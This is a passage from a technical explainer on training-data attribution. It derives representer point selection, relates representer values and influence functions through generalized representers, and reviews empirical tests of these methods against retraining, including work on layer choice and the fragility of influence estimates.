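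| TRAK | Train several models and invert one small matrix for each | Compute, project and store one gradient per model | Project one gradient per model and compare it with the stored ones |
| LoGra | Invert one small matrix per layer | Store a projected gradient | Project one gradient, correct it for curvature and compare |
| TrackStar | Compute $R^{-1/2}$ for each block | Store a corrected, projected and normalised gradient | Process one gradient the same way and compare |
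| LoRIF | Find the leading directions in each layer | Store two thin matrices per layer | Project one gradient and compare, rebuilding the stored gradients where needed |
| DataInf | Fine-tune with LoRA | Compute a LoRA gradient and its length | Compute one gradient, then combine dot products with all training gradients |
| Berdoz and colleagues | Estimate the diagonal curvature | Store nothing | Take 20 training steps and compute two losses for every training example |
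| AirRep | Run thousands of small trainings and train an encoder | Store one embedding | Encode the query and compare |
| Influcoder | Compute gradients for a sample and train an encoder | Store one embedding | Encode the query and compare |

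## Representer point selection

Representer point selection needs only the numbers that enter and leave the network's last layer, whereas an influence score compares two gradients that may each have billions of entries. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim et al., 2018) proves that under certain conditions a network's output before the softmax equals a sum with one term, called a representer value, for each training example. The sum does not estimate the effect of deleting an example, so it contains no inverse Hessian.

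### The classical theorem

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The simplest one is the dot product of their features. Each kernel $K$ defines a family of prediction functions, built from weighted similarities to chosen points, and a norm that measures the size of each function. The classical representer theorem is about the function in this family that minimises the training loss plus a penalty on the norm. Kimeldorf and Wahba proved it for the squared error in about 1970, and Schölkopf, Herbrich and Smola extended it in 2001 to other losses and penalties. According to the theorem, the best function has the form

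$$h(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x)$$

The proof splits any function in the family into a part built from similarities to the training points and a part perpendicular to all of those similarities. The perpendicular part does not affect the predictions on the training points, so it cannot lower the loss, but it increases the norm. The best function therefore has no perpendicular part, and finding it means finding $n$ numbers rather than searching a family with infinitely many dimensions.

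The theorem does not apply directly to a deep network, because the network learns its own features instead of using a fixed kernel, and training rarely finds a global minimum.

### The version for a network's last layer

Yeh and colleagues avoid both problems by considering the last layer alone. Let $f_i$ be the features of training example $i$, meaning the list of numbers that enters the last layer, and let $W$ be that layer's weight matrix, with one row per class. The output before the softmax is $Wf_i$. Suppose the training objective includes an L2 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the squared weights) on the last layer:

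$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)+\lambda\|W\|^2$$

Let $g_i$ be the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to the outputs $Wf_i$. The gradient of that loss with respect to $W$ is then the outer product $g_if_i^\top$, as in K-FAC. At a stationary point, where the gradient of the whole objective is zero,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_if_i^\top+2\lambda W=0$$

Solving for $W$ shows that the last layer's weights are a weighted sum of the training features:

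$$W=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_if_i^\top,\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{g_i}{2\lambda n}$$

Multiplying both sides by the query's features $f_q$ gives the decomposition:

$$Wf_q=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\big(f_i^\top f_q\big)$$

The proof depends on the penalty, because without the term $2\lambda W$ the gradient equation can't be rearranged to isolate $W$. The only other requirement is that the gradient with respect to the last layer is zero, so the objective does not have to be convex and the earlier layers do not have to be at a minimum.

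### Global importance and similarity

Each representer value is the product of two factors. The first, $\alpha_i$, is the training example's global importance, which has one number for each class and does not depend on the query. The second is the kernel $f_i^\top f_q$, which measures how similar the network's features are for the training example and the query. A representer value is large only if both factors are large. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) instead uses "representer value" for $\alpha_i$ alone.

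For a softmax classifier trained with the negative log-probability, the global importance of example $i$ for class $j$ is

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{y_{ij}-p_{ij}}{2\lambda n}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is the example's label and 0 otherwise, and $p_{ij}$ is the probability that the model gives to class $j$. Suppose a training image has the label "zebra", and the model gives it a probability of 0.7 for zebra, 0.2 for antelope and 0.1 for deer. Its global importances are then in the proportion 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. If a query has similar features, this image raises the query's zebra output and lowers its antelope and deer outputs. An example that the model already classifies with near certainty has almost no global importance for any class.

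Yeh and colleagues call a training example excitatory for a class if its representer value is positive, and inhibitory if that value is negative. Inhibitory examples usually resemble the query but have a different label, so they can help explain why the model did not choose a particular class.

### The three-point example again

The line fitted to $(1,1)$, $(2,2)$ and $(3,6)$ already has the required penalty and sits at an exact minimum. Its features are simply the inputs $x_i$. The penalty of half $\theta^2$ means that $\lambda=1/2$, so $2\lambda n=3$ and each global importance is a third of the point's residual. For the prediction at $x=2$:

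| Training point | Residual | Global importance | Kernel | Representer value | Representer value after refitting without (3, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.35 | −0.12 | 2 | −0.24 | 0.25 |
| (2, 2) | −0.71 | −0.24 | 4 | −0.94 | 1.00 |
| (3, 6) | 1.94 | 0.65 | 6 | 3.88 | |
| Sum | | | | 2.71 | 1.25 |

The three values add up to the model's prediction of 2.71, apart from rounding. The third point is excitatory, and the other two are inhibitory because they lie below the fitted line and pull it down.

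The decomposition does not predict the effect of deleting a training point. Removing the third term from the sum leaves −1.18, but refitting the line without the third point gives a prediction of 1.25. The third point's term is 3.88, whereas deleting the point lowers the prediction by only 1.46 (the influence estimate was 0.69). The results differ because the refitted line drops below the other two points, their residuals change sign, and both become excitatory.

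### Refitting a model that is already trained

Most trained networks do not meet the conditions of the proof. They may have had no penalty on the last layer, and the survey notes that the last layer has rarely reached a stationary point when training ends. Retraining the whole network with a penalty could produce a model that behaves differently. Yeh and colleagues instead refit only the last layer and train it to reproduce the original model's outputs:

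1. Run every training example through the network once, and save its features $f_i$ and the original model's probabilities $p_i^{\text{old}}$.
2. Keep all the earlier layers fixed. Starting from the existing last layer, minimise the cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities plus $\lambda\|W\|^2$. This problem is convex.
3. Continue until the gradient is almost exactly zero, using the full training set at every step. Suitable solvers are gradient descent with a line search, which picks the best step length each time, and L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature from recent gradients.
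4. Compute the global importances $\alpha_i=(p_i^{\text{old}}-p_i^{\text{new}})/(2\lambda n)$.
5. For each query, compute its features, take their dot product with every saved $f_i$ and multiply by $\alpha_i$.

Step 3 has to be precise because the formula divides by $2\lambda$. If the solver stops while a small gradient $E$ remains, the weights differ from the sum of the training features by $E/(2\lambda)$. At $\lambda=0.001$, the value Yeh and colleagues used in one test, dividing by $2\lambda$ multiplies the leftover gradient by 500. A smaller $\lambda$ keeps the new outputs closer to the old ones, but the solver may take longer to converge.

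Refitting to the model's outputs also removes the training labels from the formula, so they affect the representer values only through what the original model learned from them. This makes little difference if the network fits its training data almost perfectly, because its outputs then nearly equal the labels, but the difference is large in the three-point example, where the line misses every point. If we refit the line to its own predictions with a penalty of $0.005\,\theta^2$, the prediction at $x=2$ barely changes, from 2.71 to 2.70. But the representer values are now 0.19, 0.77 and 1.74, so all three points are excitatory.

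Two nearly identical lines can thus have very different decompositions, because the values only have to add up to the right output, and three numbers can do so in infinitely many ways. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) prove more generally, in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, that many sets of global importances give exactly the same function whenever the matrix of similarities between training examples is singular. They use the set that comes from the derivative of the loss, because it shows how sensitive the loss is to each prediction. That is a reasonable convention, but the model's outputs alone do not determine which set to use.

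### The evidence from 2018

Yeh and colleagues first checked that the refitted model behaves like the original. They refitted the last layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and compared the class probabilities with those computed from the sum of representer values. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images. Most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly confirms that the two sets agree on confident predictions. The check cannot show that the sum credits the right training examples, because a different set of global importances with the same total would also pass.

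The speed advantage was large. These are the average times in seconds for 50 queries:

| Data set | Influence functions, per query | Representer refit, once | Representer values, per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 267 | 7 | 0.10 |
| Animals with Attributes | 173 | 12 | 0.19 |

Representer point selection saves enough time on the first query to make up for the refit, compared with influence functions in 2018, when the solver had to start again for every query. Most of the remaining computation consists of forward passes and dot products, so it needs no gradients of the earlier layers. Since 2018, methods that store compressed gradients have made influence queries much faster.

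Influence functions also failed numerically in these tests. For more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, every training example had an influence score of exactly zero, and for roughly another 200 the largest score was between $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-28}$. Yeh and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which is almost flat where the model is very confident. The query's gradient can then be so small that a computer rounds it to zero. Computing influence on the output before the softmax would avoid this for the query, so part of the problem comes from the choice of loss rather than from influence functions themselves. The training examples' gradients can still vanish in the same way. Representer values avoid the problem because the penalty keeps the refitted probabilities slightly different from the original ones. The global importances cannot all be zero unless the last layer's weights are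 zero too.

In their most detailed example, Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, another image classifier, on Animals with Attributes, a collection of animal photographs. The model misclassified 15 of the 181 antelopes in the test set, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest inhibitory examples for the antelope class. Each of the four showed antelopes but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. Yeh and colleagues concluded that these labels taught the model to suppress "antelope" when small antelopes appear alongside large objects. They suggested removing such images or allowing several labels per image.

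This diagnosis is plausible and useful to someone cleaning the data, but the representer values do not establish that the four images caused the errors. To test that, one would have to correct their labels and retrain the model. It would also help to know whether the same images are the strongest inhibitory examples for antelopes that the model classifies correctly. If they are, they cannot by themselves explain why it misclassified these 12.

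The decomposition can also show which parts of a query affect each training example's contribution to the output. Taking the derivative of both sides with respect to the query's pixels splits the usual sensitivity map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an output, into one map per training example. For a photograph of a zebra, the overall map highlighted the animal's face. Among the top four training images, the one that showed a zebra's face most clearly had the map that focused most on the face. The other maps gave more weight to the background.

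Most of the remaining evidence was examples judged by eye. For a picture of a rhinoceros, the inhibitory examples included similar-looking elephants and zebras, while influence functions returned nothing useful. For a negative film review, the top excitatory example was another negative review, and the top inhibitory one was a positive review whose negative words described a character. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) regard the text results as anecdotal in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. In a test with deliberately mislabelled images, representer values found as many of the errors as influence functions did.

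### How much the values depend on the penalty

The penalty is part of the formula, so changing it changes the explanation. Here are the values for the three-point example at $x=2$ when we fit the line to the original labels with a penalty of $\lambda\theta^2$:

| $\lambda$ | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 6) | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −4.06 | −16.22 | 23.50 | 3.22 |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | −0.94 | 3.88 | 2.71 |
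| 5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.89 | 1.05 |

A weak penalty gives large positive and negative values that almost cancel out. If the penalty is strong, the line lies below all three points, and every point is excitatory. If we refit the line to its own outputs, the three values stay in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9 whatever the penalty, but this stability does not hold in real networks.

*Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion for Post-hoc Classifier Explanation* (Sui, Wu and Sanner, 2021) refitted a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with four penalties between 0.00001 and 0.1 and listed the top three training images for one test image under each penalty. No training image appeared in all four lists, and the lists for the two weakest penalties had no image in common. Someone using the method has no obvious way to choose between these explanations. Each list also explains a different refitted model,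 and none of these is the model that made the original prediction.

### Why one class can share the same top examples

Sui and colleagues also found that, with the penalty fixed, different queries could return the same training examples. Four test images from the same predicted class had the same top three training images, in the same order. Two positive film reviews about quite different subjects also had identical top three lists.

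This can happen because a good classifier gives similar features to all the images in a class, so the kernel hardly varies among them, whereas the global importance can vary a great deal. Suppose training example A has features $(1,\,0)$ and a global importance of 0.10, while example B has features $(1,\,0.3)$ and a global importance of 0.01. For a query with the same features as B, the representer value of A is 0.10 and that of B is 0.011. A's value is about nine times B's, and it would also be larger for nearly any other query in the class.

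Training examples with high global importance usually have a high loss, so examples the model fits poorly dominate the top of the list. The list can help with checking a data set, but it explains little about an individual prediction. The same imbalance may explain an observation in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, a method that sums dot products of gradients from several checkpoints. On handwritten digits, the top excitatory examples consistently looked like the query, but the inhibitory ones sometimes did not.

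Sui and colleagues proposed a version that needs no refit. It takes one small step from the trained last layer in a direction that raises the loss. It then uses the gradients and the Hessian at that point to write the original weights as a sum over training examples. The global importance includes the last layer's inverse Hessian, which stops a few high-loss examples from dominating. In their tests, the top images differed between queries and hardly changed with the size of the step. The results were also closer to those of influence functions, as expected with an inverse Hessian.

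*DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) keeps the refit but replaces the cross-entropy with the hinge loss used in support vector machines. The derivative of this loss is zero for every example that lies far enough on the correct side of the boundary, so those examples have a global importance of exactly zero. This leaves a short list of examples instead of thousands of small terms. One setting controls the length of the list, and a list that is too short may miss part of the model's behaviour. The refitted layer is still a substitute for the original one. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) uses a later version, DualXDA, to study a network that recognises individual gorillas.

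### What the last layer leaves out

The decomposition treats the features as fixed. If the earlier layers learned to detect horns from a training image, the decomposition doesn't count that contribution when the last layer uses the horn feature to recognise an antelope. The survey cites experiments on deliberately corrupted training sets in which some attacks were clearly visible in the last layer and others only in the first, even with the same architecture and data.

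Yeh later co-authored *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), which argues against relying on the last layer because the model's reasoning about different examples is largely shared by that point. The examples' gradients there are therefore similar, and their contributions may largely cancel out. The paper limits this argument to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification score. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes the argument. It shows that the amount of cancellation in a layer does not reliably predict how well that layer's scores work, and proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve them. The 2022 paper reports cancellation measurements for versions of TracIn, not for representer values. The objection that the last layer ignores how the features arose does not depend on cancellation, and later methods extend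 representers to other layers.

The TracIn paper notes that a representer value also explains a single output, not the loss. To explain why the model chose "antelope" over "deer", one can subtract each example's value for "deer" from its value for "antelope". Because each output is a sum of these values, the differences add up to the gap between the two outputs.

### Tests against retraining

Representer values are not meant to predict the effect of deleting a training example, but they may still rank examples usefully for that purpose. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) tested this on several models using *dattri*, a software library for comparing attribution methods. For logistic regression, representer values did better than random scores on both leave-one-out correlation and the linear datamodeling score, but for neural networks they were about as good as random on both. No method beat random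 scores on leave-one-out correlation for neural networks, so this result is not specific to representer values. On the linear datamodeling score, however, TRAK did much better than random, and influence functions computed with LiSSA did somewhat better than random.

Tsai and colleagues obtained more favourable results by removing many examples at once. They trained small convolutional networks to separate two classes, removed up to 10 percent of the training examples, starting with those that had the most negative scores for a query, and retrained. If the scores are right, the query's output should rise. The table gives the average rise, including a baseline that removed examples at random:

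| Data set | Random | Representer values | Influence functions | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.50 | 2.51 | 2.56 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 1.65 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Toxic comments | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 1.59 |
| AG News | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 2.18 |

On the images, representer values clearly identified examples that lowered the output. They did as well as influence functions on MNIST but raised the output only about half as much on CIFAR-10. On the text data, Tsai and colleagues computed influence functions from the last layer alone to save computation. Representer values and these influence functions both did poorly, and TracIn, whose gradients also cover the earlier layers, raised the output at least two and a half times as much.

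## Representers beyond the last layer, and one formula for both families

Last-layer representer values describe a refitted layer instead of the trained one, and the same few high-loss examples can rank highest for every query in a class. Later work addresses these problems by changing the global importance, the kernel or both. Influence scores are also a global importance times a kernel, so one formula covers both families, and researchers can test its two parts separately.

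### Removing the refit

Sui and colleagues call their version without a refit a local Jacobian expansion. Take a network with a single output. Let $w$ be its trained last-layer weights and $w^*$ the nearby weights after one small step that raises the loss. If the average gradient at $w$ is zero, a first-order expansion around $w^*$ gives

$$0\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla L(z_i,w^*)+H(w-w^*)$$

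where $H$ is the last layer's Hessian at $w^*$. Solving for $w$ and multiplying by the query's features $f_q$ gives one term for each training example:

$$w^\top f_q\approx\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\frac1n\,f_q^\top w^*-\frac1n\,f_q^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,w^*)\Big]$$

The left part of each term is an equal share of the nearby model's output. The right part is the last layer's influence estimate, signed so that examples that raise the output get positive values. In the three-point example, suppose each point's loss includes the penalty and $w^*$ is extremely close to $w$. Every point then gets a share of 0.90, and the influence parts are −0.20, −0.33 and +0.53. Adding the two parts gives values of 0.70, 0.58 and 1.43, which sum to the prediction of 2.71.

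An equal share cannot change the order of the examples, so this method ranks them almost exactly as last-layer influence on the output does. For three CIFAR-10 test images, Sui and colleagues listed the four strongest positive and four strongest negative training images under each method, and 22 of the 24 were the same. In a search for deliberately flipped labels, the new version found about 60 more wrong labels than the refit after checking 40 percent of the images, an improvement of about 3 percent.

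The expansion removes the added penalty, but it still requires the last layer's average gradient to be close to zero. Sui and colleagues note that this condition fails when engineers stop training early to prevent overfitting.

### Sparse and low-rank models

The original theorem relies on an L2 penalty. Models with more features than training examples often use an L1 penalty instead, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-Dimensional Models*, derive a decomposition for this case. At the minimum, every non-zero weight $\theta_j$ satisfies

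$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i\,x_{ij}+\lambda\,\text{sign}(\theta_j)=0$$

where $g_i$ is the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to the model's output. Multiplying by $|\theta_j|$ turns the last term into $\lambda\theta_j$, which makes it possible to solve for the weight. The prediction for a query is then

$$\theta^\top x_q=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(-\frac{g_i}{\lambda n}\Big)\sum_j|\theta_j|\,x_{ij}\,x_{qj}$$

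The new kernel weights each feature by how much the model uses it. Suppose a model has weights 2 and 0, a training example is $(1,\,10)$ and the query is $(1,\,-10)$. The plain dot product is −99, so the two inputs look like opposites. The new kernel gives +2 because the second feature has weight 0.

A similar derivation works for low-rank recommender systems, which predict ratings from a few hidden factors describing each user and each film. It decomposes a predicted rating exactly in two ways: as a sum over other users who rated the film, and as a sum over other films that the user rated. Tsai, Yu and colleagues merge the two into a single list.

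They tested the L1 version by removing the 1 to 5 percent of training examples that most lowered a query's output, then retraining. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 1.36 million features, this raised the output by 7.5 on average, compared with 5.2 for examples chosen using the plain dot-product kernel and 4.9 for those chosen using influence functions. On a larger news collection, the new kernel was only slightly ahead of influence functions, at 3.17 against 3.07, but about 25 times faster.

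Many recommender systems have no explicit penalty, so Tsai, Yu and colleagues assume that the low-rank form acts as one. The values then no longer have to add up to the predicted rating, but they still worked fairly well. On Amazon video-game ratings, scaled to run from −1 to 1, removing the ratings that the values identified as supporting a prediction lowered it by 0.18, compared with 0.12 for an approximate influence function and 0.07 for random removal.

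### Every score as an importance times a similarity

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar use the name generalized representers for all scores of the form

$$s(z_i,q)=\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x_q)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the global importance of the training example and $K$ is any suitable kernel. To see how influence functions fit, let $h(x)$ be the network's output. By the chain rule, the gradient of a training example's loss is $g_i\,\nabla h(x_i)$. Substituting this into the influence formula, with the query's output in place of its loss, gives

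$$-\nabla h(x_q)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z_i,\theta)=(-g_i)\;\cdot\;\nabla h(x_i)^\top H^{-1}\nabla h(x_q)$$

The factor $-g_i$ depends only on the training example, and the rest is a kernel. Replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix leaves the neural tangent kernel:

$$K_{\text{NTK}}(x_i,x_q)=\nabla h(x_i)^\top\nabla h(x_q)$$

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small gradient step that raises the output on one input also raises it on another. The gradient of the output with respect to the last layer's weights is the features that enter that layer, so the kernel in representer point selection is the last layer's part of the neural tangent kernel.

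| Method | Global importance | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Representer point selection | $-g_i/(2\lambda n)$, after the refit | $f_i^\top f_q$ |
| Influence functions | $-g_i$ | $\nabla h(x_i)^\top H^{-1}\nabla h(x_q)$ |
| TracIn, at one checkpoint with learning rate $\eta$ | $-\eta\,g_i$ | $\nabla h(x_i)^\top\nabla h(x_q)$ |

In the three-point example, the gradient of the output is $x$ and the inverse Hessian is 3/17. Multiplying the representer values of −0.24, −0.94 and 3.88 by 3/17 gives −0.04, −0.17 and 0.69, which are the influence estimates from the earlier table with the sign reversed. The two methods differ only in scale when there is a single parameter, but with two parameters the inverse Hessian can reverse a sign, as in the two-pixel classifier.

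The local Jacobian expansion also fits the formula, except for its equal shares. Sui and colleagues count the inverse Hessian as part of the global importance, but it sits between the query's features and the training example's, so it changes which examples count as similar.

TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints. Both $g_i$ and the kernel change during training, so the sum generally can't be written as a single importance times a single kernel. For instance, a training example might matter for one kind of query early in training and for another kind later.

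### What the axioms require

Tsai and colleagues justify their formula with a list of conditions that scores should satisfy:

| Axiom | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Self-explanation | An example with a score of zero for itself has a score of zero for every query |
| Symmetric zero | If A has no effect on B, B has none on A, provided that both have non-zero scores for themselves |
| Symmetric cycle | Around any loop of training examples, the product of the scores is the same in both directions |
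| Continuity | A tiny change to the query changes the scores only slightly |
| Irreducibility | For any set of training examples, the matrix of their scores for each other has a non-negative determinant |
| Efficiency | The scores of all training examples add up to the prediction |

Their uniqueness theorem states that scores satisfy the first five axioms if and only if each score is a global importance times a continuous, positive-definite kernel. The proof recovers the importances from the asymmetry of the scores. If A's score for B is 6 and B's score for A is 2, A must have three times B's importance, because the kernel is symmetric. If B's score for C is 4 and C's score for B is 1, B has four times C's importance. A then has 12 times C's importance, and the cycle axiom ensures that comparing A and C directly gives the same ratio. Dividing each example's scores by its importance leaves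 the kernel.

The theorem fixes the form of the scores but not the kernel or the importances. Its irreducibility axiom also prevents an example from having a negative score for itself, because the determinant for a single example is just that score. The point $(1,1)$ violates this, since its global importance of −0.12 gives it a score of −0.12 for itself. Taken literally, the axiom excludes ordinary representer values and influence scores, which need negative importances. It is a sensible condition on the kernel, but not on signed scores.

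The two symmetry axioms rule out one-sided effects between training examples by assumption. Exact deletion effects in linear regression have the required form, since each is the example's residual divided by $n(1 - \text{leverage})$ and multiplied by the inverse-Hessian kernel. But in a deep network, removing example A may change the features the model uses for example B, while removing B leaves the features for A unchanged.

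### Should the scores add up to the prediction?

The efficiency axiom separates the two families most clearly, but the uniqueness theorem does not include it. Representer values satisfy it by construction, but influence scores do not. At a minimum without a penalty, the training gradients cancel, so the influence scores of all the examples add up to zero. True deletion effects do not satisfy the axiom either. In the three-point example, the exact changes from deleting each point in turn total about −1.2, while the prediction is 2.71.

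Efficiency also leaves a great deal open. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?*, fit a linear model to a network's features and use each case's recorded outcome as its global importance. The kernel is a dot product of features with the inverse of their summed products in between. With a penalty added to the fit, their method gives a third exact decomposition of the three-point prediction:

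| Training point | Representer value | Local Jacobian expansion | Outcome times kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.24 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| (2, 2) | −0.94 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| (3, 6) | 3.88 | 1.43 | 2.12 |

All three columns come from the same line and add up to 2.71, apart from rounding. But they differ on whether the first two points raise or lower the prediction, and on which of the two matters more. The local Jacobian expansion adds up only because of the equal shares, and the same adjustment would make any set of scores efficient.

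Efficiency is a reasonable requirement for dividing a fixed total, such as a payment to the people who supplied the data, but choosing one column over the others would still need a separate reason. Someone who wants to know which examples to remove should not require efficiency, as the earlier case of a false sentence on a hundred pages shows.

The decomposition must also be of the model being explained. Yan and colleagues' sum equals the fitted model's score, not the network's. They prove that the two models choose the same action if the fitted model's winning margin is more than twice the largest difference between the two models' scores. Even then, the network may have chosen that action for different reasons.

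### Which parts predict the effect of removing data

Tsai and colleagues compared importances and kernels using the previous section's removal test, in which a larger rise in the query's output is better. They trained 50 networks for each image data set and 200 for each text data set, and explained ten test inputs per network. The networks were small, with about 95,000 parameters for images and 1.6 million for text. More than 90 percent of the text networks' parameters were word embeddings, the first-layer lists of numbers that represent each word.

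They tried three ways of computing the global importance. One refits a kernel model to the network's outputs, as in representer point selection. Another uses the loss derivative $-g_i$ at the end of training. The third, which they call tracking, sums the example's loss derivative times the learning rate over every training batch that contains the example.

| Global importance | Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Toxic comments | AG News |
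|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refit | Neural tangent | 1.88 | 2.27 | not run | not run |
| End of training | Neural tangent | 2.41 | 2.81 | 1.10 | 1.88 |
| Tracking | Neural tangent | 3.52 | 3.26 | 2.08 | 2.56 |
| Tracking | Last layer | 3.44 | 2.26 | 1.34 | 2.14 |
| Tracking | Inverse Hessian | 3.66 | 3.46 | 0.42 (last layer only) | 0.92 (last layer only) |

Tracking made a large difference on every data set. Even with the last-layer kernel, it scored 1.34 on toxic comments, where ordinary representer values had scored 0.37. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss derivatives carry little information once the network has converged. An example that changed the network a lot early in training may have almost no loss left at the end, so a score based on the final derivative would understate its influence.

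Tracking with the neural tangent kernel also beat TracIn on CIFAR-10 and both text data sets. TracIn did better on MNIST, with 4.20, though the confidence intervals overlap. The tracked scores combine derivatives from the whole run with a kernel from its end, so they no longer add up exactly to the output. Losing this property, called efficiency, did not make the scores less useful on this test.

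### Which layer to use for text

The inverse-Hessian kernel was the best of the tracked kernels on images and by far the worst on text. Tsai and colleagues attribute the poor text result to using only the last layer, but that can only be part of the explanation. The plain last-layer kernel uses the same layer and the same importances, and it scored 1.34 and 2.14 where the inverse-Hessian kernel scored 0.42 and 0.92. The inverse Hessian, or the LiSSA estimate of it, must have made the scores worse.

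*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* gives further evidence that the last layer is a poor choice for text classifiers. It applies TracIn to the word embeddings instead. A text's gradient with respect to a word's embedding is zero unless the word appears in the text, so the score is a sum over the words that the query and the training example share. The score also depends on context, because the gradient reaches the embedding through all the later layers. For two sentence pairs that had the same label and used "not" to negate a liking for something, the word's gradients had a dot product of 0.34. The dot product was −0.12 when the labels differed, and close to zero, at −0.05, when the other text used "not" in the phrase "not only".

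The main test used a small BERT model fine-tuned on 50,000 comments to recognise toxic ones. Removing the 10 to 100 training examples that word-embedding scores ranked as most opposed to the correct answer, then retraining, raised the model's prediction for the correct class by 0.149 on average. Choosing the examples with last-layer influence functions, representer values or last-layer TracIn raised it by only 0.014 to 0.023. A baseline that replaced the last layer's feature similarity with a word-overlap measure raised it by 0.063. With RoBERTa, a later model, the advantage was smaller. Word-embedding scores gave an increase of 0.033, compared with 0.023 for last-layer influence functions.

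Shared words cannot explain all of this. Word-embedding scores still did better than last-layer scores (0.026 versus at most 0.010) when the embeddings stayed fixed during training and the candidates were only the 5,000 training comments with the least overlap with the query. Much of the remaining signal came from markers that the model adds at the start and end of every text and from other very common words. Without these, the word-embedding result fell to 0.001.

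Results on larger models do not support a general rule in favour of the first layer. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* tested four models, the largest being Mistral 7B, on classification data with deliberately wrong labels. It removed the 30 percent of examples with the lowest average influence on a validation set, then retrained the model. Computing influence from the final classification layer usually gave the worst results, but early and middle attention layers often did better than the embeddings. On Llama-3.2 1B, no layer did better than removing examples at random.

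The last layer's poor results also depended on how the test combined the scores. Averaging over validation examples lets a few very large scores dominate. When the test instead used each validation example's scores as votes for which training examples to remove, TracIn on Mistral's classification layer rose from 12th place to a tie for first. These results concern cleaning a whole data set, so they do not show which layer is best for tracing a single output.

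### How far representers have reached large models

A last-layer decomposition of a language model would need a term for every training token, and each term would have one global importance for every token in the vocabulary. A billion training tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000 would give $10^{14}$ importances. Recent methods for large language models mostly still compare internal representations but don't express the prediction as an exact sum.

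*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which traces undesirable responses to training data, stores for each example the model's internal representation of the final prompt token and the gradient at the first response token. It ranks training examples by how similar these are to the query's, using a layer chosen with a small set of test prompts. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), the source of the AirRep encoder, trains the representation itself. Both methods compute similarity scores, which are not shares of the model's output.

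*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) keeps the exact sum by following every training step. It starts from the network's output before training and expresses each later change as a sum of contributions from the training examples, plus a term for weight decay. Each contribution is a dot product between the example's part of the parameter update and the query's output gradient, averaged along the path of that update. The derivation covers AdamW, the optimiser commonly used for language models. The decomposition reproduced every classification decision of three small networks when each average was computed from 100 points. With only ten points, it matched a small transformer's answers in modular arithmetic 75 percent of the time.

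Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Their main findings were about which layers changed in each phase of pretraining, not which documents influenced a particular output. An exact sum requires the parameters at every step, and saving 1,000 steps of a model this size takes 6.8 terabytes at four bytes per parameter. Using only some of the steps saves space but makes the sum approximate.

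## What influence functions estimate in a deep network

Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between influence estimates and the effects of retraining, but in a network with only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested a wider range of networks and found that the estimates were often poor. Later research suggests that much of the mismatch arises because the formula estimates something other than the effect of retraining.

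### The fragility study

Basu and colleagues began with Iris, a set of measurements of 150 flowers from three species, because a network for this task is small enough that they could compute its Hessian exactly. They trained each network for 60,000 steps. To measure the true effects, they deleted one training flower at a time and continued training from the trained weights for 7,500 steps. They compared the estimated and measured effects of the most influential sixth of the training set on the test flower with the highest loss.

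In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deepening the network to eight layers also lowered it considerably. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and Basu and colleagues suggest that this sharper curvature makes the first-order approximation worse. Approximating the inverse-Hessian-vector product instead of computing it exactly lowered the correlations only slightly, so the solver was a small part of the problem.

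They then returned to Koh and Liang's small convolutional network on 10 percent of MNIST. For the 100 most influential training images, the estimates were accurate on many queries, but the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries. For 100 images at the 30th percentile of the influence scores, the correlations were much lower.

For larger networks, Basu and colleagues used the 40 most influential images and continued training for 6 percent of the original number of steps. The table gives rank correlations for the query with the highest loss and for a query with the median loss. LeNet is a small convolutional network with 44,000 parameters, and the VGG and ResNet models are much deeper.

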